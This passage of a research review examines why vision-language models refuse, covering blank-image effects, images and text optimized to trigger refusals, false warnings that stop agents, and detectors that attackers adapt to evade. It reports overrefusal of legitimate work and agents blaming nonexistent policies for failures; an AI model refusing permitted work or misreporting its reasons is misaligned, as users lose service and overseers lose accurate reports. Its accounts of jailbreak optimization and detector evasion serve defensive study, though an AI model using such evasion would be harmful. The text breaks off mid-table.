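Other work suggests that an image can interfere with a model's recognition of harm. Zou, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs*, trained simple classifiers to identify unsafe requests from the internal states of two older VLMs. In the middle layers, the classifiers were about 90% accurate on text. On requests with images, they labeled about 95% of the safe requests as safe, but also about 70% of the unsafe ones. Even blank images moved the model's internal state toward "safe", and harmful requests were more likely to succeed when the image moved it further in that direction.

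Those findings are correlations, but the researchers also tested an intervention that removed the part of the image's effect that pointed toward "safe" and left the rest. With typographic images, this reduced LLaVA-1.5-7B's attack success rate from 69.3% to 39.7%. In four models, the share of harmless requests misclassified rose by at most 1.6 percentage points. But these requests were ordinary questions, and a lower refusal threshold might show up only on borderline ones.

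Zou and colleagues describe the problem as distorted perception of safety, but they may have measured the models' inclination to refuse instead. They read the internal states at the last token of the input, where Zhao's team found that text models encode refusal instead of harmfulness. The image may have made the models less inclined to refuse without making the requests seem safer. Zou and colleagues also examined a defensive prompt that tells a model to inspect images carefully. It moved the internal states toward "unsafe" for both harmful and harmless requests, as one would expect if it lowered the threshold for refusal.

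A large enough change to a model's internal state, in any direction, might disrupt its behavior. To control for this, *A Cross-Architecture Audit of Direction-Based Inference-Time Defences in Vision-Language Models* (Yin, Bodin and colleagues, 2026) compared subtracting the average effect of attaching a harmless image with making a random change of the same size. In one layer of LLaVA-1.5-7B, the subtraction raised refusals of harmful requests with images from 15.9% to 61.9%, while the random change left them at 15.9%. The subtraction clearly outperformed the random change in 13 of 15 cases, which covered three layers in each of five vision-language models.

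The benefit depends heavily on how refusals are counted. Yin and colleagues mainly searched for standard refusal phrases, and this method showed an average gain of about 41 percentage points. When they used a language model as the judge, it counted many more of the original answers as refusals, and the average gain shrank to about eight points. The random change still had almost no effect.

Zhang and colleagues investigated where the blank image acts. Language models process an input from left to right, so an image placed after a request can't affect the internal states of the request's tokens. The threshold still shifted clearly in 14 of the 19 settings where the image came last. In those settings, the image must have affected something between the end of the request and the end of the answer.

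To test this, the researchers stopped everything after the image from drawing on it, but left the image in place. The table gives refusal rates for some of the requests they tested:

| Model and requests | Text only | Blank image | Blank image, access blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-VL, harmless | 42.6% | 19.9% | 52.7% |
| MiMo-VL, harmful | 93.9% | 67.9% | 96.0% |
| LLaVA Clean, harmful | 61.1% | 29.2% | 55.0% |
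| LLaVA Mixed, harmless | 54.3% | 67.8% | 62.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, harmless | 46% | 82% | 55% |
| Kimi-VL, harmless | 10% | 26% | 17% |

Blocking access to the image undid some or all of the image's effect in four models. The change for Kimi-VL, which the researchers tested on only 100 requests, was too small to be conclusive. With the image blocked, MiMo-VL refused more than it did with text alone, so either the block itself or the changed positions of later tokens also affected its refusals.

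The researchers also measured the refusal signal that Zhao and colleagues had identified. In three of the five models, it had already moved in the same direction as refusals before the model wrote its first word. In Qwen3-VL-8B, this movement accounted for 56% of the change in refusals of harmless requests. In Kimi-VL and LLaVA Mixed, refusals changed but the signal didn't move, so it can't fully explain why refusals change.

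The last experiment changed Qwen3-VL-8B's internal state directly. Zhang and colleagues calculated the average change that the blank image causes at the last token of the input, then added it to requests without an image or removed it from requests with one. As a control they used a random change of the same size. Each condition used the same 100 harmless requests:

| Change to the internal state | Refused, text only | Refused, with blank image |
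|---|---|---|
| None | 44 | 81 |
| Image's average effect added | 65 | – |
| Image's average effect removed | – | 64 |
| Random change added | 39 | – |
| Random change removed | – | 79 |

A change at a single position thus reproduced about half of the image's effect, and the random change did not. The experiment covered only one model. It used only harmless requests because the model refused 97 of 100 harmful ones with or without the image.

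Together with the work on text models, this suggests that blank images shift the model's threshold for refusing. If a model encodes harmfulness at the end of the request, an image that comes afterwards can't have changed that signal. But the model could still reassess the request at a later token, and Zhang and colleagues don't say whether its judgment of harm changes.

### Does this explain Cisco's refusals?

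The blank-image effect can't directly explain why optimization changed refusals in Cisco's experiment, because the models received an image both before and after optimization. For that explanation to work, the optimized pixels would have to move the threshold further than the original image did.

The photographs offer some evidence against that, because very different pictures usually moved the threshold about as far as a blank one did. One exception was Kimi-VL-A3B-Instruct, whose threshold shifted by +0.64 with a blank image but only +0.12 with the 20 photographs. Zhang and colleagues also didn't test optimized images, which might affect a model in ways that everyday photographs do not.

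Balakrishnan and Mendapara suggested that changing the pixels could affect the overall image representation that feeds into a model's safety reasoning. They proposed this to explain how a model might stop refusing text it could already read, but the same mechanism could also make a model start refusing without getting better at recognizing harm.

Recognition is the more plausible explanation for GPT-4o's new refusals in 6-pixel type, since most of them replaced reports that the text was unreadable. The optimized pixels may also have lowered the model's threshold for refusing. Mistral's refusals are harder to interpret because it had probably already understood at least part of those requests.

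Cisco's data can't settle either case because all the requests were harmful. The data provide *H* but not *F*, and both are needed to calculate sensitivity or the criterion. For example, Mistral's increase from one refusal in 50 to seven raised *z*(*H*) by 0.97. If refusals of harmless text stayed the same, *d*′ also rose by 0.97, but if *z*(*F*) rose by 0.97 too, *d*′ didn't change and the whole increase was a threshold shift.

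### A test that could tell them apart

Researchers could repeat the experiment with harmless text. They would degrade and optimize pictures of harmless requests in exactly the same way as pictures of harmful ones, bringing each picture closer to its own text. They would also apply random changes of equal size to both kinds of picture, as Yin and colleagues did with internal states. If the model can read the text in every version, the explanations predict different results:

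| Explanation | Harmful text, optimized | Harmless text, optimized | Both kinds, random changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better recognition of harm | More refusals | No more refusals, perhaps fewer | No change |
| Optimized pixels lower the threshold | More refusals | More refusals | No change |
| Any disturbance lowers the threshold | More refusals | More refusals | More refusals |

The harmless requests would have to be borderline, because a test with recipes and travel questions could easily fail to detect a lower refusal threshold. Suppose that optimization lowered Mistral's threshold by 0.97, enough to account for all of its new refusals. For harmless requests that it refuses only 0.1% of the time, the rate would rise to about 1.7%, or less than one refusal in 50 requests. For requests that it refuses 40% of the time, like the ones Qwen3-VL-2B received, the rate would rise to about 76%.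 That increase, from 20 to 38 refusals in 50, would be hard to miss.

Legibility also needs checking, because it can distort both measures. Imagine a model that refuses 97% of the harmful requests and 10% of the harmless ones that it manages to read. Optimization raises the share of legible images from 20% to 80% and changes nothing else:

| | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | *d*′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
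| 20% of images legible | 19.4% | 2% | 1.19 | 1.46 |
| 80% of images legible | 77.6% | 8% | 2.16 | 0.32 |

By these formulas, sensitivity appears to have improved and the threshold appears to have dropped, although the model never changed how it treats text it can read. Researchers should therefore ask the model to transcribe each image and compare only the images it can read both before and after optimization. This would leave few images for GPT-4o when the type is very small. In that case, a sharp image of the same text would be a better comparison, because it shows how often the model refuses the request when it can read the text and no pixels have been optimized.

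Random changes are a useful but imperfect control, because optimized pixels have a structure that random noise lacks. Another control could be to optimize a picture toward an unrelated harmless text, with the same limit on pixel changes. If that also made the model refuse readable harmless requests more often, the increase in refusals would not depend on making the picture's own meaning clearer.

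For open models such as Qwen3-VL-4B, researchers could also measure the harmfulness and refusal signals before and after optimization. If the harmfulness signal increased for harmful text but not for harmless text, that would be evidence that the model had recognized harm, while an increase in the refusal signal alone would support a threshold shift. Researchers would first have to find where the model encodes harmfulness when the request is inside a picture, since Zhao and colleagues located that signal in written instructions.

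## Can optimization cause refusals of harmless requests?

In 2024, researchers made vision-language models refuse harmless questions about ordinary photographs by optimizing small changes to the pixels. Later studies found that false warnings, empty database results and harmless pictures can also make models refuse legitimate requests. A refusal alone is therefore weak evidence that a model has recognized harm.

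### Images optimized for refusal

The search in Cisco's experiment brought each image closer to its text, without regard to refusals. In *Refusing Safe Prompts for Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Shao, Liu and colleagues (2024) optimized for refusal directly, using a score that was high when a model was likely to answer with a stock apology. The images and questions were all harmless.

The researchers tested four open models: LLaVA-1.5, MiniGPT-4, Qwen-VL-Chat and InstructBLIP. They took 100 pairs of images and questions from each of four collections, three with everyday images and one with the faces of celebrities. An attacker may not know what a user will ask, so they optimized the images using sample questions that were more or less similar to the real ones. These are the average refusal rates:

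| Sample questions used in the search | Real question about the image | Real question unrelated to the image |
|---|---|---|
| The real question itself | 93% | 92% |
| Rephrased versions of a similar question | 92% | 91% |
| General questions | 88% | 86% |

LLaVA-1.5 refused none of the questions from one collection when the images were unchanged, but refused 88% to 94% of them after the images were optimized. The models refused the unrelated questions almost as often, although these only tested common sense. GPT-4, the judge, counted an answer as a refusal if it contained words such as "sorry". This criterion is loose, but it matches the output that the search was designed to produce.

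The images had almost no effect on models the researchers hadn't targeted. When they optimized images against LLaVA-1.5 and asked unrelated questions, Qwen-VL-Chat refused 8% of the time and the other two models 1%. When they targeted three models at once in a test with ten pairs, those models refused 80% to 90% of the questions, and the fourth refused none.

GPT-4o and Mistral weren't among Cisco's surrogates, and in Shao's tests even images designed to cause refusals rarely affected untargeted models. This makes it less likely that Cisco's images accidentally worked in the same way.

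More optimization didn't always produce more refusals. When the search used the real question, the refusal rate rose and then leveled off. When it used other questions as samples, the rate eventually fell. Shao and colleagues attribute the fall to changes that had become too specific to the samples. This again looks like over-optimization of a proxy, since the sample questions stood in for the real ones.

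Altering an image doesn't necessarily cause refusals, either. The researchers adapted an older method that optimizes the image without sample questions. This method reduced LLaVA-1.5's accuracy from 92% to 48%, but the model refused only 2% of the time.

The countermeasures they tested had a price. The table shows results for LLaVA-1.5, with accuracy measured on images that nobody had optimized:

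| Countermeasure | Refusals of optimized images | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | About 90% | 92% |
| Adding random noise | Near 0% | About 80% |
| Cleaning the image with an image-generating model, one step | Below 20% | 82% |
| The same, two steps | Near 0% | 78% |
| Retraining on optimized images | About 60% | Much lower |

Cleaning the image also made the model 8% slower with one step and 13% slower with two.

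Two years later, much of the same team presented the method as a way to protect privacy. *Leave My Images Alone* (Shao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes that people alter their photos before posting them, so that nobody can use a model to extract names or locations in bulk. The method also worked on two newer models. With general sample questions, Phi-4-multimodal refused 83% of questions about the images and Qwen2.5-VL refused 82%. The method requires access to a model's internals, so the team didn't test closed commercial models.

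The 2026 paper also points out that the same search could target any other response. The search makes a chosen sequence of words more likely, in this case an apology. The optimized image might make the model represent the input as harmful, or it might only make the apology more likely. Neither study measured the models' internal signals for harmfulness and refusal, so we can't tell which.

### Text that sets off safeguards

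Short pieces of text can have a similar effect. In *LLM Safeguard Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2025) studied false positives, in which a safeguard treats a safe request as unsafe. They searched for text that would cause false positives when added to general questions, programming tasks, math problems and reading exercises.

Some of their targets were filters, so those results are blocks and not refusals. With access to the internals of Meta's Llama Guard 3 filter, the researchers made it block more than 97% of safe requests in most of their tests. The chat model Vicuna refused up to 99.9%. Without access to internals, the rates were lower:

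| Target | Safe requests blocked or refused |
|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 51–87% |
| GPT-3.5 | 16–53% |
| GPT-4o | 12–16% |

Text optimized against Llama Guard 3 affected only 0.7% of requests to GPT-4o. Zhang, Xiong and Mao suggest that reasoning makes models like GPT-4o more resistant. That explanation is doubtful because GPT-4o isn't one of OpenAI's reasoning models.

These experiments are less clear-cut than those with photographs because the researchers derived the added text from harmful requests, so it may have kept some of their meaning. Banning a list of toxic words barely changed the rate for Llama Guard 3, so obvious keywords don't explain that result. The same ban lowered the rate for the first version of Llama Guard from 96% to 81%.

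Defenses had drawbacks here too. With two of them, the filters caught fewer than 30% of unsafe requests and blocked more than 10% of safe ones, even without an attack.

### False warnings to AI agents

More recent models can decline legitimate work because of a plain sentence in a document, without any optimization. Xiao (2026), in *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface*, tested this with AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks using software tools. Xiao placed a false compliance warning in material the agent would read during a legitimate task, while the official records showed no restriction.

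The table gives the share of 51 tasks that each agent completed without the warning but failed to complete with it:

| Model | Original instructions | Instructions emphasizing caution |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 21.6% | 64.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.5% | 41.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.8% | 86.3% |

Gemini completed 96% of the tasks that had no warning under both sets of instructions, so the extra caution didn't make it generally less capable. However, the cautious instructions required agents to stop if they found any sign of a restriction, so the 86.3% partly measures how well Gemini followed instructions.

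In seven of the tasks, Xiao compared two descriptions of the same legal restriction, one with emphatic warnings and one that only stated the facts. DeepSeek's model stopped every time it read the warnings and never when it read only the facts, which suggests that it reacted more to the alarming wording than to the situation. But the emphatic version also explicitly told the agent not to proceed, and the difference disappeared for the same model on publishing tasks.

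An agent may even invent a safety reason for a refusal. Singh (2026), in *Guardrails as Scapegoats*, gave four older models harmless requests for business records, then made the database return empty or broken data. With neutral instructions, the models blamed a nonexistent policy or similar restriction in 1 of 396 answers. When the instructions mentioned privacy and data security, this rose to 15 of 380, which is still rare. Nine of the 15 concerned medical records.

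### Harmless pictures that look dangerous

Unaltered images can also cause mistaken refusals. *MOSSBench* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) contains 300 everyday requests with images that might cause a model to refuse. A third of the images contain something that only looks dangerous, such as a model dinosaur in an exhibit. Another third show harm in order to oppose it, such as a poster against domestic violence. The rest could be interpreted as harmful, but that interpretation is unlikely. In one, a girl holds a parrot and the user asks whether it is safe to "put it in a cage".

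The researchers tested 20 models, some of them both through the company's website and through the interface for software developers (the API). Human raters counted these refusals:

| Model | Looks dangerous | Opposes harm | Unlikely reading | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus, website | 46% | 95% | 88% | 76.3% |
| Claude 3 Opus, API | 4% | 44% | 44% | 30.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, API | 30% | 31% | 43% | 34.7% |
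| GPT-4o, API | 14% | 8% | 2% | 8.0% |

The gap between the two versions of Claude may come from stricter instructions or additional filters on the website. Some of the requests also may not have been harmless. For 9% of the requests, most of the five people who checked each one thought an AI couldn't answer without providing harmful content.

To find out why models refused, the team took 30 requests that had caused refusals and gave Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro a correct description of each picture. When something only looked dangerous, the models often stopped refusing. They had apparently misread the picture, for example by mistaking a toy gun for a real one. For the other two types, the models usually still refused, even after the researchers also explained what the user meant, so misreading the picture can't account for those refusals.

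These models are old, but newer ones also refuse harmless requests. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that Qwen3-VL refused 43.7% of the harmless requests in one test set when its instructions emphasized safety. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) tested six models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on text prompts. The models refused at most 2.8% of the prompts in XSTest, an older collection of harmless requests, but 15.2% to 45.2% of those in FalseReject, which is newer and harder.

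### What a refusal says about recognition

There are thus at least three ways in which an image can lead to a refusal:

| Cause | Is the request harmful? | Does the model have to recognize harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful text becomes clearer | Yes | Probably |
| Someone optimizes the image for refusal | Not necessarily | Apparently not |
| The image has some incidental feature | Not necessarily | No, though it may see harm by mistake |

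Incidental features include alarming objects and sometimes the mere presence of an image, as Zhang and colleagues found with blank ones.

A refusal is stronger evidence that a request is harmful when the model rarely refuses harmless requests under the same conditions. Suppose a model receives equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, all with images optimized for refusal, and refuses 88% of the harmless ones. Even if it refused every harmful request, only 1/1.88, or 53%, of its refusals would be for harmful requests, so a refusal would be almost no evidence that a request was harmful.

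By contrast, models refused pictures of readable text mostly when the text was harmful. In their picture-description test, Ren and colleagues paired each harmful instruction with a harmless version that kept the same structure. GPT-4.1 refused 70.4% of the 1,200 harmful pictures and 0.6% of the 1,200 harmless ones, so more than 99% of its refusals were for harmful text. All 18 models refused the harmful versions more often, and 17 of them refused fewer than 2% of the harmless ones.

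Both versions were images, so something in the words must have caused the difference. The models may have reacted to alarming vocabulary without judging what the text meant, and the harmless versions may have been too innocent to reveal a low refusal threshold. Still, the result supports the view that models usually refuse readable harmful text because of what it says. Refusals can also have other causes, which researchers have to rule out before treating a new refusal as recognition of harm.

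### When a service refuses its users

A service that wrongly refuses a user's request is unavailable to that user, even if it works for everyone else. Security researchers call an attack that causes this a denial of service, and a user can become a victim just by opening someone else's file.

Shao and colleagues imagined a company posting images online that make a competitor's model refuse. Users would see the product fail without knowing why. In the privacy version, an altered photo that stops a stranger's model from extracting a location could also stop a blind person's software from describing the scene.

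Documents can cause the same problem. *Machine Against the RAG* (2024) describes "blocker" documents, which target systems that look up documents before they answer. The system retrieves a blocker document for one particular question, and the document then prevents it from answering. In *From Shield to Target*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that a malicious document can also cut off access without a refusal, by stalling the safety checker that an agent depends on.

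An attacker needs access to the target model's internals to optimize the photographs, and a way to change what the user sends to use the optimized text. A false warning only has to be in something the agent reads, so it is the more practical threat to current systems.

Models also refuse harmless requests when nobody is trying to make them refuse. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examined 2,390 conversations from an authorized network-defense competition. The models refused 12.2% of the requests, all of which were legitimate. They refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of similar requests without such words.

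Whether a refusal comes from the model or a filter makes little difference to a user. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, a filter stopped 794 of 7,664 prompts before they reached Claude Opus 5, and the model refused another 790. Of the prompts the filter stopped, 517 came from sets labeled harmless.

Xiao told agents to check a warning against official records or the content itself before stopping, and labeled each source by how far the agents could trust it. Just telling them to be less cautious could make them ignore real dangers. On 15 document tasks with false warnings, Gemini's completion rate rose from 13% under the cautious instructions to 100% under the new ones, and GPT-5.4's rose from 33% to 73%. On 16 publishing tasks, GPT-5.4's rate rose only from 31% to 38%. In a separate test with seven documents that were actually confidential, GPT-5.4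 leaked three under the new instructions and two under the original ones.

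## Can optimized inputs be detected from the responses they cause?

A defender can't tell from a single refusal that someone optimized the input, since models also refuse many inputs that nobody has optimized. But the defender can check how the answer changes after a slight alteration to the input, whether different programs find the same content in an image, what happens inside the model, and which similar requests came before.

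Detectors based on such evidence often catch more than 90% of attacks in tests. They catch fewer when attackers adapt to them. If optimized inputs are rare in ordinary use, most alarms may be false.

In a blog post, Balakrishnan and colleagues suggest flagging risky images by embedding distance, which takes little compute. However, Balakrishnan and Mendapara did not test their optimized images against any detection-based defense, so evidence about detection has to come from other kinds of attack.

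### Altering the input slightly

Optimization fits an input closely to particular models, so a small change to the input, such as mild blur, may undo the effect. A defender can give the model an image and several altered copies, then compare the responses. If the model refuses one version and answers another, the image is suspicious.

Comparing a model's answers to altered copies of an input should work well on the images that Shao's team optimized to cause refusals, because random noise eliminated nearly all of those refusals. Clear pictures of text are harder to detect. In *SelfGuard*, Jing, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested JailGuard, a detector that uses this method. They measured AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen harmless input. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. JailGuard scored 0.80 on one mixed collection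 of attacks but only 0.52 on a collection of typographic images, probably because slight changes leave large, sharp letters readable, so the model's answers stay the same.

A detector can also compare embeddings instead of answers. In *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) measure how similar an image is to 70 general descriptions of things such as animals, vehicles and food. They then shift the image slightly, blur it or alter its contrast, and measure how much the similarities change. A small neural network uses these and other measurements to decide whether someone has optimized the image.

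In one test with a 5% false alarm rate, using only the similarities to the broad categories detected 74% of optimized images. Adding the measurements from altered copies raised this to 88%, and the full detector reached 93%. The full detector took about 29 milliseconds per image, compared with 6 for a simple check of the classifier's confidence, mostly because it had to encode each image four times. These attacks made a classifier mislabel photographs, so the results don't show how well the method would detect inputs optimized to cause refusals.

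Refusals can also change without any optimization, as Larsen found by sending models the same prompts repeatedly. Barely legible text makes this worse. If someone blurred Cisco's optimized images, GPT-4o's new refusals might turn back into reports that the text was unreadable, but the same could happen with ordinary small print. The defender would first have to measure how often blurring changes the responses to unoptimized images in this way.

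### Comparing a transcript with an embedding

Some filters use text-recognition software to transcribe an image and then check the transcript for harmful requests. In their second blog post, Balakrishnan and colleagues argue that an optimized image can remain unreadable to such software while the target model reads it. The filter would then miss the request. This is plausible, but they report no measurements from such a filter.

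If the software finds no text in an image but an encoder places the image near a harmful request, a defender has reason to look more closely. Cisco's optimization might make this mismatch easier to detect, because it moves the image closer to the request according to several publicly available encoders, which a defender could also use.

Measuring embedding distance requires a text to compare with the image. Cisco's researchers knew which request each image contained, but a defender usually doesn't. Transcription software could supply the text, but only if it can read the image. The defender could instead compare the image with a list of known harmful requests, but a new request might not be close to any of them.

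A small distance also says more about legibility than about harm. A clear photograph of a receipt should be close to its own text too. And as the type-size results showed, it doesn't reliably predict whether a particular harmful request will succeed. Balakrishnan and colleagues published the average and spread of the JinaCLIP distances at each type size. If the distances follow bell curves, one can estimate how often an image with larger type would have a smaller distance than an image with smaller type:

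| Type sizes compared | Larger type has the smaller distance | ASR, GPT-4o | ASR, Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 10 pixels | 81% of the time | 3.5% → 6.4% | 10.5% → 21.6% |
| 10 and 28 pixels | 95% of the time | 6.4% → 5.7% | 21.6% → 18.0% |

Attack success rises sharply only between 8-pixel and 10-pixel type, but the distance separates those two sizes less well than it separates 10-pixel from 28-pixel type. A threshold on distance would therefore poorly predict which images are likely to succeed.

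Embeddings can be compared without a transcript by denoising the image. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) describes a score that is the similarity between an image and its accompanying text, minus the lowest similarity found after denoising the image. A large drop suggests that the image's meaning depended on fine pixel patterns. In Cisco's attacks, though, the accompanying text was only an instruction to follow the instructions in the image, so its similarity to the image would reveal little about the hidden request.

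Mismatches can also arise without optimization. *Seeing the Threat* (2025) found that a Llama model consistently refused to transcribe text from images, citing personal identity, even though its image embeddings carried information about the text's meaning. A PDF's stored text can also differ from its page image. *CrackedPDFs* (2026) points out that a detector that reads only the text may miss an attack in the image, while one that reads only the image may miss hidden content in the file. Checking both covers more attacks, but a difference between them doesn't prove that the input was optimized.

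A transcript also doesn't show how a model will respond to the image. *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?* (2026) tested whether models would carry out instructions planted in documents. They did so in 71.0% of cases when given the original text, 41.8% when given a transcript with recognition errors, and 1.1% when given the page image. A filter that checks transcripts could therefore flag many images whose instructions the model would not have followed.

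### Looking inside the model

Someone who runs a model can also examine its internal states. *SALLIE* (Azov, Rivlin and Shtar, 2026) stores the model's states at the last token of about 65,000 labeled inputs. For a new input, the detector finds the most similar stored examples in each of several layers and calculates what share of them were malicious. It flags the input if the average share across layers exceeds a threshold, and it can do this before the model writes an answer.

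For images given to Microsoft's Phi-3.5 model, this detector reached an F1 of 0.99 with no false alarms. F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct. But the threshold has to suit the model. For images given to Google's Gemma-4-E2B, the F1 was 0.68 with a threshold chosen for other models and 0.98 after Azov and colleagues adjusted the threshold.

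There is a further problem with many such tests. The malicious images are often pictures of text, while the harmless ones come from collections of ordinary pictures and questions. A detector could then score well by recognizing pictures of text, whether or not the text is harmful. Jing and colleagues checked for this by replacing the ordinary pictures with pictures of harmless text, using similar variations in font, size and color. The table shows AUROC:

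| Detector | Harmful text vs. ordinary pictures | Harmful text vs. harmless text |
|---|---|---|
| HiddenDetect, 7B model | 0.81 | 0.17 |
| HiddenDetect, 13B model | 0.97 | 0.59 |
| JailDAM | 0.83 | 0.54 |
| SelfGuard | 0.999 | 0.998 |

HiddenDetect looks for refusal-related patterns in a model's internal states. Its score of 0.17 means it gave the harmless text a higher suspicion score than the harmful text 83% of the time. The harmless requests came from XSTest and often sound dangerous, so the detector may have reacted to alarming words. SALLIE raised no false alarms on harmless images, but those images came from collections of ordinary pictures and questions, so the result might not hold for harmless screenshots or scanned letters.

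SelfGuard, the detector that Jing's team built, processes the image and accompanying text with a separate encoder rather than using the target model's internal states. It learns from harmless examples and altered versions of them. Its near-perfect result calls for some caution because every harmless picture of text came with the same short instruction. If the harmful pictures came with a different one, the detector could have used that difference to tell them apart.

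Both types of detector did well on images with pixels optimized to make a VLM give harmful answers. HiddenDetect's AUROC with the 7B model was about 0.98 at every limit on how much the pixels could change, and SelfGuard's ranged from 0.96 to 0.999. None of these images had been optimized to evade the detectors, and Jing and colleagues leave fully adaptive attacks to future work.

### Following a refusal as it develops

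A detector that examines only the end of an input may miss the point where a refusal forms. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal*, studied where refusals form in text models. They paired harmful requests with harmless ones that differed in one key word. For each pair, they copied internal states from the harmful request into the model while it processed the harmless one, and checked whether it then refused.

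Across 40 pairs, the states most likely to cause a refusal were in the middle layers, just after the harmful word. The effect then weakened, but partly recovered at the end of the input. Hu and colleagues call this pattern a refusal trajectory. They trained a small neural network, SALO, to recognize it across many tokens and layers.

SALO was particularly useful against attacks that add optimized text after a harmful request. On Llama 3.1 8B, it caught 85.4% of these attacks, while a detector that measured a fixed refusal direction at the last token caught 0.4%. The added text comes too late to change the states that formed while the model processed the request, so traces of the refusal remain there even if the text suppresses it at the last token.

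That protection doesn't extend to Cisco's images. The optimization changed the picture of the request itself, so it could change every internal state the request produces. SALO also depends on the model recognizing the harm, so it can miss encoded requests the model doesn't understand. Its alarms may be most reliable for requests the model would have refused anyway, which limits how much protection they add.

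### Evading a detector without losing the request

Hu and colleagues also tested an attacker with full access to the model and the detector. The attacker optimized the added text for two goals at once, to make the model comply and to lower SALO's suspicion score. They used 70 harmful prompts and the model Qwen2.5-7B:

| Result | Optimized for compliance only | Also optimized to evade SALO |
|---|---|---|
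| Attack detected | 98.6% | 84.3% |
| Harmful answer | 25.7% | 7.0% |
| Harmful answer and not detected | 1.4% | 1.4% |

The number of attack prompts that escaped detection rose from one to eleven, but only one produced a harmful answer in each case. Many of the other attempts failed because the added text damaged the meaning of the request. For example, the model interpreted a request about manipulating financial markets as a question about a programming tool.

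An attacker who wants to evade a detector has to balance compliance against detection by maximizing a score such as *C* − *λD*. Here *C* measures how likely the model is to comply, *D* measures how strongly the detector flags the attack, and *λ* is the weight given to evasion. If the detector responds to harmful meaning, changes that reduce *D* tend to remove the meaning the attacker needs, so *C* falls too. If the detector instead responds to something incidental, such as an odd pattern of noise, the attacker may be able to remove it and leave the request intact.

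An embedding-based detector might force a similar tradeoff on Cisco's attack, because the search brings an image closer to a harmful text and evading the detector would mean moving it away again. But the target model and the detector's encoder might process the image differently, so an attacker could try to keep the text readable to the target model but not to the detector. Nobody seems to have measured how difficult that is.

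Hu and colleagues conclude that an attacker can't suppress the refusal signal without erasing the harmful meaning, but their experiment is too narrow to establish that. It tested one text model and one value of *λ*, which gave much more weight to evasion than to compliance. Attack success might have fallen partly because the search concentrated on evasion. One of 70 attempts produced an undetected harmful answer, so the 95% confidence interval for the true rate extends to nearly 8%. Zhao, Huang and colleagues also found that models can represent harmfulness and refusal separately, so an attack might weaken one signal while leaving the other in place.

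Detectors for images can lose more accuracy. Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested attackers who took their detector into account, using three attack methods on two collections of photographs:

| Collection | Average AUROC, ordinary attacks | Average AUROC, adapted attacks |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.995 | 0.793 |
| STL-10 | 0.986 | 0.838 |

They don't report how many of the adapted images still fooled the classifier, so it isn't clear how much evading detection weakened the attack. An adaptive test is more informative if it reports both detection and attack success, as Hu's team did. Otherwise, a detector can seem to have failed seriously when the attack evaded it by corrupting the attacker's own request.

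### Finding a series of similar requests

Many automated attacks work by trial and error. They send a request, check whether the service refuses or blocks it, change it slightly and try again. Each request may look unremarkable, but together they form a series of near-copies with changing outcomes.

*Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* (Sabolić, Basani and colleagues, 2026) tested a filter that uses this history. One language model classifies each request separately, while an embedding model groups requests with similar meanings. When a group is large enough, a second language model checks a sample from it, starting with any requests that the first model blocked. If the second model classifies the group as harmful, the filter blocks every later request in that group.

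The defense reduced the success rate of one automated attack from 77% to 0% and of another from 80% to 9%. An attack counted as successful if it got a harmful request past the filter, and the experiment didn't examine answers from the model behind the filter. Attackers who adapted to the defense succeeded in up to 100% of cases.

Detecting attacks from request history is easier for image classifiers, because few ordinary users send many nearly identical pictures. Chatbot users often ask similar questions for harmless reasons, so a filter has to assess the purpose of a group of requests. An attacker can also spread requests over many accounts, so the history has to cover all users. When the filter blocks a group of requests by mistake, it also blocks everyone who later asks about something similar.

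Cisco's attack would leave almost no request history to examine, because the search ran on surrogate encoders and the target model received only the finished image. An attacker who sent each image once would produce no series of similar requests, although one who tried several versions might.

### Refusals as information for attackers

An attacker learns from a refusal that the latest attempt failed. *Proactive Defense Against LLM Jailbreak* (Zhao, Peng and colleagues, 2026; first released in October 2025) showed that automated attacks use this feedback to improve later attempts. A defense that makes refusals clear and consistent can therefore help an attacker who can keep trying.

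ProAct, a proposed defense, replaces refusals with decoys. When the model refuses a request for safety reasons, a second model receives only a short summary of the request and writes an answer that looks harmful but contains nothing useful. A third model checks whether the decoy is convincing, and if it isn't, the second model writes another. The attacker's program then mistakenly counts the decoy as a success and stops.

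The researchers tested ProAct on six models with four automated attacks and four collections of harmful requests. The average drop in attack success ranged from 11 percentage points for GPT-5-mini, which already resisted most of the attacks, to 61 points for Qwen2.5-7B. Attacks that unfolded over a conversation were harder to stop. In one case, such an attack on a Llama model still succeeded 69% of the time, down from 79%. Combining decoys with a filter on the model's output worked better. On GPT-4.1-mini, the same attack succeeded 8% to 26% of the time with the filter alone, and 0% to 2% with both.

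ProAct acts only after a refusal, so users whose requests the model accepts never see a decoy. But models sometimes refuse harmless requests. Someone with a legitimate question would then get a deceptive answer instead of an honest refusal, and might not realize it was useless. Decoys would also mislead researchers who measure a model's behavior by counting its refusals.

Cisco's search never used the target's answers, so hiding refusals wouldn't have affected it. Hiding them could only make it harder for an attacker to find out which finished images worked.

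### When optimized inputs are rare

Even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms if the thing it looks for is rare. Suppose that one image in 10,000 is optimized, and that a detector catches 98.6% of optimized images but also flags 1% of all others. The detection rate is SALO's from the test without evasion, and the other two numbers are assumptions. Out of a million images:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
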